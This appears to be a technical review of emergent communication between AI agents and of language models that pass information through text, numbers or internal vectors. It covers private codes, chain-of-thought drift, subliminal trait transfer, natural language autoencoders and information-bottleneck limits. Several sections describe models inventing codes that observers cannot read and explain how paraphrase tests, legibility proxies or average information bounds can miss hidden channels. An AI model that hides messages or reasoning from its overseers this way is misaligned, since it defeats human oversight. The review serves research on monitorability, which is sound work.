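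They then changed the game to encourage more general meanings. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the agents could no longer rely on details of one photograph. Purity rose by 4 to 7 points in the four designs they tested both ways, and they concluded that the agents were now coordinating on general properties of objects. However, purity also rises by chance when the sender uses its symbols differently, and in three of the four designs the margin over chance shrank.

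The game gives the agents little reason to name objects. Choosing between two photographs takes 1 bit, while naming one of 463 kinds takes 8.9 bits, more than one symbol from a vocabulary of 100 can carry. If one symbol means "the brighter photograph" and another means "the darker one", the agents can win every round in which the photographs differ in brightness without communicating whether they show cats or cars. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, later used a similar example and described the original study's evidence for human-like words as mixed.

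### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions of the game, training each from 100 random starts. They first calculated how similar each pair of test photographs was in the sender's internal representations, in the receiver's and in the original input vectors. They then measured the rank correlation between these lists of similarities. A score of 1 would mean that two lists put all the pairs in the same order.

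In the 96 runs that learned the same-photograph game, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four runs that failed, they scored 0.39 with each other and stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Successful training therefore moved both agents away from the input and towards a shared representation of their own.

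Inside the sender, photographs of the same kind of object became less alike, with their average similarity falling from 1.94 standard deviations above the mean to 0.57. The similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The agents never had to tell two dogs apart, so they might have harmlessly learned to ignore differences between dogs, but that would have made photographs of the same kind of object more alike.

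Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers, which contain no objects. The table gives the success rates of the best run for each version of the game. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Training game | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

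Giving the agents different photographs did not solve the problem. It also made the game much harder to learn, and only 19 of the 100 runs succeeded. In the successful runs, the agreement between the agents' representations was 0.90, while their agreement with the input was about 0.4.

A code that names objects such as cats and cars should fail on noise, while a comparison such as "brighter" works on any two inputs that differ. But the noise result doesn't rule out that the symbols carried some information about objects. A sender that scores how animal-like an input is would give two noise vectors slightly different scores, so "the more animal-like one" would still identify the target. Such a code would also explain why two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. The drop in similarity between photographs of the same object is better evidence that the agents had lost information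 about objects.

The researchers also showed the sender each of 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, changing which vector was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The researchers took this as a sign that the symbols express a comparison between the two vectors. A symbol that means "brighter" has to change when the target changes, whereas one that describes the target alone, as "dog" does, should stay the same if both vectors have that property.

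However, much of this result follows from the agents' success. When both targets produce the same symbol, the receiver cannot tell which one the sender means and is right half the time. A success rate of 95% therefore requires the symbol to change in about 90% of pairs. A sender that described each target separately could also change its symbol in 99% of pairs if it used 100 symbols equally often. A more direct test would keep the target and replace only the other input. The symbol would stay the same if it named the target, but would often change if it compared the two inputs.

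### Why winning doesn't require shared meanings

Agents can develop an opaque code even when the sender cannot compare the target with other images. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) showed the sender only the target, which the receiver then had to find among 128 photographs. The agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. When noise replaced the photographs, they succeeded 43.4% of the time with separate image-processing networks and 84.7% with a shared one, compared with 0.8% for guessing.

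Dessì and colleagues then randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the photographs during training, so that the sender and receiver saw different versions of the target. Success on noise fell to 0.8%, the rate expected from guessing, and success on photographs fell to about 82%. The symbols now grouped photographs in ways that people could partly recognise, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. It is unclear why this worked when showing the agents different photographs, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, had not, because the two studies also differed in the number of candidates and in how the agents learned to process images.

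Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that agents can play such a game as well as possible with messages that have no consistent meaning. Suppose the sender sees only the target and the receiver has two candidates to choose from. The receiver has to guess only if both candidates would produce the same message. The probability of this is

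Σ P(m)²,

where P(m) is the share of inputs for which the sender uses message m. With 100 messages in equal use, it happens once in 100 games, so the receiver is wrong once in 200. The formula depends on how often the sender uses each message but not on which inputs share one. Dogs, bridges and telephones could all share a message at no cost, as long as the receiver can learn the whole assignment.

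The result is different if the receiver has to reconstruct the input and training penalises the squared distance from the original. The receiver's best answer to a message is the average of all the inputs for which the sender uses that message. The error is smallest when those inputs are similar, so an optimal code gives similar inputs the same message. The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any function and that the sender can learn at least one consistent code.

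In practice, agents trained to pick out a target did not develop completely arbitrary codes. Ben Zion and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, inputs that shared a message varied 31% less than they would have if the messages had been shuffled at random. When agents were trained to reconstruct the input instead, the reduction was 64%.

Designers can also keep the goal of identifying a target but make the target a general concept. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) gave the sender several examples of a concept, such as red triangles, and asked the receiver to recognise other examples of it. They scored how closely messages matched concepts, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. On artificial shapes, the score rose from 0.04 in a game about single objects to 0.66 in the concept game. Agents in the single-object game were still right 98% of the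 time on new combinations of shape and colour, so their success did not show that their messages matched the concepts. The concept game was harder, and its agents were right only 75% of the time on new concepts.

### Private codebooks

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used a world small enough for them to work out what each symbol meant. It contained 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. An answerer agent saw one object, and a questioner agent had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The researchers held back about a fifth of the objects to test whether the agents could describe new combinations of familiar properties.

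| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three versions scored 100% on the training objects. Their scores on new objects correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, a total consistent with 13 objects and six tasks for each. The differences are large but come from few objects.

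With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. For example, the replies 14 and 31 stood for a filled red triangle, and so did 40 and 1. Two replies can carry 12 bits, twice the 6 bits needed to identify any of the 64 objects. Objects missing from training had no code, so the agents usually failed on them.

In the second version, the agents had one question symbol for each kind of property and one answer symbol for each value, which should have been enough for a simple language. Instead, the questioner put the whole task into its first symbol. The answerer then used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol stood for different values in different tasks.

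In the third version, the two replies could carry exactly 4 bits, just enough to choose among 16 pairs. That limit alone would rule out synonyms but still allow an arbitrary numbering of the pairs. Removing the answerer's memory made such a numbering unworkable. In the second round, the answerer could no longer access the first question or its first reply, so each reply could depend only on the object and the current question. The questioner had to ask about one property at a time. Its symbol Y came to mean "shape" and X came to mean "colour", and the reply 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

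### Sending little more than the task needs

Agents with a large vocabulary may still send messages that carry little information. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an eight-digit binary number and showed a receiver some of its digits. The receiver had to output all eight. The sender could choose from 1,024 symbols, enough for 10 bits, so it could have sent the whole number every time, but the entropy of its messages stayed close to the number of digits the receiver was missing. If the receiver lacked three digits, the messages carried about 3 bits.

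The same happened when the agents sorted pictures of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The messages carried only slightly more information than needed to name the class, although the training objective did not penalise extra information. During training, the entropy of the messages fell if it started above the minimum needed and rose if it started below.

Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that a sender and receiver have difficulty coordinating on a lot of information through discrete symbols. To test this, they gave the training pictures random labels, which the agents could learn only by memorising each picture. Agents with a continuous connection memorised almost all the labels within 150 passes through the data, while agents whose channel was close to discrete during training had learned less than 20% after 200 passes.

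This contrasts with soft concept bottlenecks, which carried details of the image that the task didn't need. The difference fits the finding that agents sent more information when training used a softer approximation to discrete symbols. Training tends to keep the entropy low, but the channel could still carry 10 bits. The researchers also measured entropy only in runs that had learned the task, which were about a fifth of the runs with one training method.

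Kottur and colleagues' first answerer seems to be a counterexample, since it described the whole object when the questioner needed only two properties. It may have done so because a shorter answer would have required the agents to agree on a code for the questions too. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) also reports signs of a pressure towards low entropy, from a broader search over more than 1,000 training runs, but describes it as a correlation that still lacks a theoretical explanation.

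A symbol can carry few bits and still not mean what its designer expects. If half of all photographs show animals, a symbol for "animal" or "not animal" carries 1 bit, and so does a symbol for "brighter" or "darker". Kharitonov and colleagues point out that a preference for low entropy would explain Bouchacourt and Baroni's results, because comparing brightness takes far fewer bits than naming objects. Pressure to send less information can therefore lead agents away from human concepts when a simpler property is enough to win the game.

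### Messages that have no effect

A message with an obvious meaning may still have no effect on the other agent's decisions. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes the other agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed at random every round, and both agents saw them and exchanged messages before acting.

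One agent appeared to announce its next action. Lowe and colleagues measured the mutual information between its messages and its actions as 0.20 with two possible actions, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight. They then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. This made communication impossible, but the mutual information was similar, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60.

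The apparent signal arose because each agent used a single network to produce both its action and its message. Training organised the network's internal values according to the agent's upcoming action, so the message also reflected that action, even when the researchers never trained the part that produced the messages. With separate networks for messages and actions, the mutual information fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02. As with the soft concepts for fours and fives that never appeared, information reached the interface even though there was no incentive to put it there.

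Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message, and nothing else in the game, and checking whether the receiving agent's action probabilities changed. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and more than 97% of games with four or eight. The receiving agent could already predict its partner's action from the rewards.

Kharitonov and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the receiver all eight digits. The sender's messages still contained a lot of information about the number, but shuffling them among games barely affected the receiver's accuracy. Their finding that messages carry little more information than the task needs therefore applies only when the receiver uses the messages.

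Correlation can also miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other uses the announcement to choose its best response. If the rewards change at random, the best response to the same announcement varies between rounds. Over many rounds, the announcement and the response are uncorrelated, even though the second agent relies on the announcement every time. Measuring the effect of changing the message separately in each round avoids this mistake.

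The choice of replacement also matters. Setting every message to zero may confuse a network that never saw zeros in training, even if the original messages held nothing useful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) therefore also tests language models that exchange internal vectors by substituting a real message from a different example. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) applies a similar test to learned symbols, but cautions that an effect on the receiver does not show that people can interpret a symbol's meaning. A code for "brighter" and "darker" would pass such a test, because swapping the symbols would make the receiver choose the wrong photograph.

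## Language models that pass information through text and numbers

Language models start with English, unlike agents trained from scratch, whose symbols have no meaning at first. Most of what the models write therefore has an obvious meaning, and some safety designs depend on people being able to read it. But a model can come to use a word differently from its readers, and a message can carry information beyond the meaning of its words.

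### Codes invented unprompted and on request

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* prompts existing models, without further training, to play a referential game with ten pictures. In the plain version, the sender describes the target in ordinary language within a word limit. When limited to a single word, some senders make up words without being asked. GPT-4o does this 46% of the time on flags, 14% on photographs and 64% on artificial scenes of simple solids, but almost never when allowed two or more words.

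Some of these invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, but "Varok" and "Zylo", which GPT-4o used for the artificial scenes, are not. They also brought no visible benefit, since GPT-4o pairs found the right scene 50% of the time with one word, and Qwen2-VL pairs, which invented no words, did so 51% of the time. A third model, Pixtral, invented words most of the time on all three sets of pictures but succeeded about as often as it would have by guessing, so its words hardly worked as a code.

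The more effective codes were ones the researchers requested. When they told GPT-4o to invent a concise language, its pairs identified 89% of flags from descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79% in ordinary language. A receiver that wasn't told about the new language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the artificial scenes. The researchers also asked for codes that an outside observer would not understand. In one version of that test, the receiver never saw the sender's code and had to devise its own from the same pictures. Two copies of GPT-4o still identified 71% of flags, far more than pairs of different models did. Copies of the same model tend to make similar choices, so their codes can partly match without prior agreement.

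Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a longer task in *GLOSSOGEN*. One agent sees the symptoms of a sick, cube-shaped alien, and the other has the treatment instructions. Every character they send uses up a second of the available time. A treatment follows one of 14 templates, with slots for up to six faces of the cube, three intensities and a duration. Ignoring duration, there are at most 252 treatments, which can be encoded in 8 bits, so an English sentence is much longer than necessary.

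The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds with GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but when they had 150 characters and a separate channel for discussion between rounds, they developed terse codes that the researchers describe as incomprehensible to people. Average perplexity, which measures how poorly an older language model trained on English predicted the messages, rose from 320 to about 1,700.

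These codes fall between unprompted and requested. The researchers did not supply a code, but they provided a channel in which agents could improve their language, and no new language developed without it. Perplexity rises with any abbreviation, so it overstates how opaque the messages were. Since the agents settled their conventions in the discussion channel, its transcripts should explain much of the codes' meaning. New agents learned the codes without such explanations, by observing past messages and actions, even when they ran on weaker models that had never developed a code themselves.

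### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

A single model can also develop its own way of using words in its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) compared two kinds of training in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for keeping the steps readable. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, running each method five times per model.

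They define language drift as

LD(π) = E[D(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))],

where x is a problem, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and π is the model's distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in nats, for a predictor that expects the model's text and receives human text. E averages this over problems.

Nobody can compute P, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They cut each chain of thought short at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three other small models guess the answer from the fragment without seeing the problem. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

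| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility gap | Gap between sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The gaps summarise the difference between the two methods over all ten cuts. A negative gap means the reinforcement-learned text was harder to follow. In the last column, the readers were other runs of the same model trained by the same method. The first accuracy column counts a problem as correct if the untrained model's first or last answer was right, because the untrained models kept generating and answering further questions.

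Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that each run drifts in its own direction. The pattern held when they compared versions with similar accuracy. The models also relied on their written chains of thought, since swapping in a different one made the original answer less likely.

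Three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. The proxy also measures more than language, because a muddled argument in plain English makes the answer hard to guess too. The models in the supervised runs all imitated the same solutions, which would make it easier for them to read one another's text.

### The theorem about drift and reward

Sullivan and Koller also prove that for every cap ε on drift, some higher cap δ permits a higher expected reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the final answer, that vocabulary and text lengths are finite, and that both people and trained models give every possible combination of reasoning and answer a nonzero probability. They also assume that the answers in the training distribution are not all equally likely.

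The ideal model always gives the most likely answer and assigns every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, so the ideal model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the ideal model into the best model allowed under the cap ε produces a model that earns more reward. The mixture's drift must therefore exceed ε, because no model within the cap earns more than the best one. Its drift is still finite because it gives no answer a probability of zero. This drift is the higher cap δ.

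The infinite drift comes from never giving a wrong answer and is unrelated to readability. If people get a kind of problem wrong one time in ten, a model that writes exactly as they do, except that it is wrong one time in a million, has a drift of 1.06 nats. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69 nats, so by this definition it is closer to human language than the more accurate model.

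The example also suggests that a cap can have very little effect on reward. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds only about 0.23 nats of drift, so a cap just above 1 nat would barely lower reward. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they do not establish how steep the trade-off is, and they did not test this theorem experimentally. They argue correctly that if people reason wrongly about a hard problem, a model that attaches right answers to the same reasoning must have changed what the words mean. However, the model could instead write a correct argument that people can follow but seldom think of.

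Better evidence of a performance loss comes from the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller report that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning more readable but its performance worse.

### Certifying that two agents use a word alike

One response to shifting meanings is to test each word before relying on it. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, show two agents the same events and ask whether a term such as "spam" applies. Each agent answers yes, no or neutral, and a public record keeps the answers. If p is the share of contradictions among the k events on which both agents took a side, the protocol calculates an upper estimate of the true contradiction rate:

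u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. It certifies the term if u is below a chosen threshold and the agents took sides often enough. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons even if the agents never contradict each other. For decisions that matter, the agents then use only certified terms.

In simulations with six colour words, the protocol reduced disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1% (a 72% cut) when the agents' meanings differed moderately, and from 40.7% to 1.8% (a 96% cut) when their meanings were unrelated. But in 95 of the 100 runs with unrelated meanings, the protocol certified no words, so the agents had no words left to communicate with. That is the right result for such agents, but "96% less disagreement" does not describe it well.

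Schoenegger and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of a small language model to apply different content-moderation policies. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. "Misleading", "spam", "escalate" and "harmful" did not, and a moderation system would struggle without the last of these. Disagreement fell by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%, but two terms and 50 test events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure is only one or two contradictions.

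Certification can also become outdated. When the researchers changed one simulated agent's meanings after certification, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting and removing the affected word brought disagreement back to about 2%.

The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. It certifies only single words, so two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". Because it compares the agents only with each other, they could also agree perfectly on a meaning that no person would recognise. As with accurate concept labels, agreement on what a word means does not limit what other information its use can convey.

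### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference can pass from one model to another through text that contains no words, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it may now say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

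The numbers can carry far more information than is needed to identify a favorite animal. Ten numbers below 1,000 can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 such answers can carry about a million, while choosing one animal out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. This capacity doesn't explain why a student trained only to predict numbers ends up with a preference about animals. Unlike CycleGAN's two generators, the teacher and student were not trained to encode and decode information for each other.

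*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal values. The instruction to love cats acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to those values. This shift makes the model favour cats and, for no meaningful reason, also makes some numbers slightly more likely. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce the altered numbers by learning a similar shift, which makes it favour cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the effect nearly disappeared. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

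In some models, much of the effect can survive without the original order of the numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Tang and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Among students that exceeded every control, the probability of the target animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when the teacher was the same model, but by only 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed.

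A student model may pick up a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, scored each student on 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 nats, and for "vermilion" by only 0.16. Testing only for the teacher's trait would have missed most of the change.

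### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. In their experiments, the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced no effect.

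Subliminal learning also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 1% when tested with the default instruction of Qwen, the model it was built on. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel.

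In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the rise and fall came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for every rank. Low ranks need larger adjustments, so models trained at those ranks had barely learned anything at the shared rate. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as the rank rose.

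Whether full fine-tuning transferred the preference depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a rank-1 student 87%. With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning and every rank tested transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few lists, but with many lists it is simpler to learn the shift that produced them all.

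Other studies found similar results. Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports little decline in transfer between ranks 8 and 256 in a different model. Its fully fine-tuned cat students still generated cats more often than the original model.

LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, although with LoRA the effect appears with far less data. In each case, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherently, so their figures show what can happen more than what usually happens. They also tested students under the same default instruction as in training, so their results don't challenge the finding about context. The same numbers had almost no effect on one student and a large effect on another, which is a problem for anyone checking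 a dataset.

### Text trained to carry a model's internal values

In May 2026, Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which deliberately use text as an interface. One language model, the verbaliser, describes in English another model's internal values at some point in its calculation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover those values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

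The arrangement resembles CycleGAN's round trip through a map, and the text might likewise contain a private code. Bogdan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions in ways that preserved their meaning. Reconstruction did not collapse, so most of the information does not depend on exact wording, though they acknowledge that this might change under stronger training pressure. The test would miss a code in which mentioning one topic stood for another, because a paraphrase keeps the topics.

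A description can also be wrong without containing a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that good reconstruction does not require every claim in a description to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared descriptions from 40 conversations. Each internal state's own description scored higher than descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons, so the text carried specific information. But the paper predicts that this score cannot distinguish a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim, because training rewards only what helps to tell one internal state from another.

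Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as detecting when a misleading hint had influenced a model or when the model had made something up. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some fell with longer training. A possible explanation is that the text gradually came to suit the reconstructor better than a human reader, although a decline in scores alone does not show that the text contains a hidden code.

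## Noise and information penalties as capacity limits

Rounding and codebooks limit an interface by reducing the number of messages it can pass. Designers who want to keep real-valued units can instead add random noise to each value before the next part of the network receives it. The noise obscures the later digits, and a formula from 1948 gives the amount of information that still gets through. A related method lets the network learn how much noise to add, and adds a penalty to the training loss for the information the interface carries. Training then favors sending less information, but the penalty does not impose a fixed limit the way noise can.

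### The capacity of a noisy unit

Suppose a unit outputs a number x and the next part of the network receives y = x + n, where n is fresh noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The signal power S is the average of x², and the noise power N is the average of n². Shannon derived the capacity of this channel in two steps.

The information that y gives about x is the uncertainty in y minus the uncertainty that remains once x is known. Only the noise remains, so I(x;y) = h(y) − h(n), where h is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. Because the noise is independent of the signal, y has an average power of S + N. Among all distributions with a given power, the normal distribution has the largest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × power). The capacity is therefore

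C = ½ log₂(2πe(S + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

A sender reaches this value when x is itself normally distributed. (Shannon's own formula lacks the ½ because he counted bits per second, and a signal of bandwidth W amounts to 2W separate numbers per second.)

With a signal power of 9 and a noise power of 1, the capacity is ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, about as much as a choice among three symbols. Without noise, a probability stored in the usual 32-bit format could carry about 30 bits. For 112 bird concepts, the noise would reduce the total from about 3,360 bits to 186.

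A yes-or-no concept such as "stripes" uses at most 1 bit, which still leaves at least 0.66 bits for other information. But the unit from the earlier example could no longer tell zebras, tigers, horses and lions apart without error, since that takes 2 bits. At least 0.34 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the answer would be wrong at least 4.5% of the time.

### What has to hold for the limit to bind

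The formula assumes that the signal power is bounded. If the network doubles the unit's outputs, S rises from 9 to 36 and the capacity rises to 2.6 bits. For strong signals, each further doubling adds about 1 bit. Training tends to increase the outputs because larger outputs make the noise less harmful and the next layer can easily scale them down again.

Clipping every output to the range from −3 to 3 closes it, because S then cannot exceed 9. Clipping is stricter than a limit on average power, which allows occasional large outputs. Shannon found no exact formula for the capacity under a peak limit, but his upper bound for strong signals is about 1 bit per value below the capacity under an average-power limit of the same size.

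The noise also has to stay on when the system is in use. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained image classifiers with noise in the interface, then set the noise to zero in some tests, with no noticeable effect on the results. A developer could therefore switch the noise off, perhaps to get repeatable answers, and see no change in performance, even though the capacity would return to whatever the number format allows.

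Repeated use also weakens the limit. In their main tests, Alemi and colleagues drew 12 noisy samples of the interface for each picture and averaged the predictions. Twelve copies of a value with independent noise carry as much information as one copy with a twelfth of the noise power. A unit with S/N = 9 could pass ½ log₂(1 + 12 × 9) = 3.4 bits about the same picture, roughly twice the limit for a single use.

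### A bound that training can minimise

With fixed noise, the designer must decide in advance how much information each unit can carry. Alemi and colleagues instead had the network learn this amount during training, with a penalty on the information it passed on. This required a version of I(X;Z), the information that the interface Z holds about the input X, that they could calculate during training.

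Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q), the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. As Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, write it, mutual information is exactly

I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))],

where p(z|x) is the distribution of interface values for one input, p(z) is the mixture of these distributions over all inputs, and E averages over inputs. If the interface values for one picture look much like those for any other, the divergence is small and the interface reveals little.

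The mixture p(z) is hard to compute, because it depends on every input the network might receive. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a simple fixed distribution r(z). Inside the logarithm, p(z|x)/r(z) equals p(z|x)/p(z) times p(z)/r(z), so the average splits into two parts:

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the bound

I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

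The choice of r determines how tight the bound is. For example, a unit whose output is always 3 or −3, with noise power 1, can carry at most 1 bit. If r is a normal distribution with variance 1, the divergence is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. If r has variance 10, the divergence is ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, which is Shannon's capacity for a signal power of 9.

Alemi and colleagues trained the network to minimise the prediction error plus β times this bound, with the variance of r fixed at 1. The encoder learned a mean and a noise level for each unit. As β approached zero, the noise levels shrank towards zero and the network became almost deterministic.

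On handwritten digits, an interface of 256 units gave an error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound was between about 10 and 100 bits. Error rose sharply once the information fell below log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, the amount needed to identify one of ten digits.

They then tried ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features extracted by an existing network. With β = 0.01, the interface carried about 45 bits per picture by their estimate, and accuracy was 80.12%. With β = 0, the estimate exceeded 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. Cutting the information by a factor of more than 200 did not reduce accuracy, and may have improved it by reducing overfitting. But 45 bits is far more than the 10 bits needed to identify a class, or the 20 needed to identify one photograph among a million.

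The gain in accuracy is not reliable. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, used features from a different network and found that the penalty slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Their own variant reduced accuracy less. It bounds the whole training objective more tightly by improving the prediction term, but leaves the bound on I(X;Z) unchanged.

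### An average is not a cap

Both I(X;Z) and its bound are averages over inputs, so they can be small even when a few inputs produce long messages. Suppose an interface passes the same neutral value for 999 inputs out of 1,000 and a 1,000-bit message for the remaining one. Its mutual information with the input is about 1.01 bits, hardly more than one yes-or-no answer, so anyone who checked only the average would conclude that the interface was extremely narrow.

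During training, β sets how much each unit of information adds to the loss, so the network can lower its loss by sending more information wherever this reduces the error by more than the added penalty. Suppose that for one unusual picture, the network would otherwise give the right answer a probability of only 1 in 150, an error of 5 nats. At β = 0.01, removing that error would offset the penalty on a message of up to 500 nats, or about 720 bits. The average of 45 bits on ImageNet therefore doesn't show how long the longest message was.

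Such messages incur a smaller penalty when the noise is learned. A unit that can reduce its own noise can carry about 1 more bit each time it halves the noise level, and the bound also rises by about 1 bit. If the noise is fixed, the unit has to double its output to gain each bit, which roughly quadruples its penalty when the output is large. A network with many units can still spread a long message across them, but a single unit can't carry much of it.

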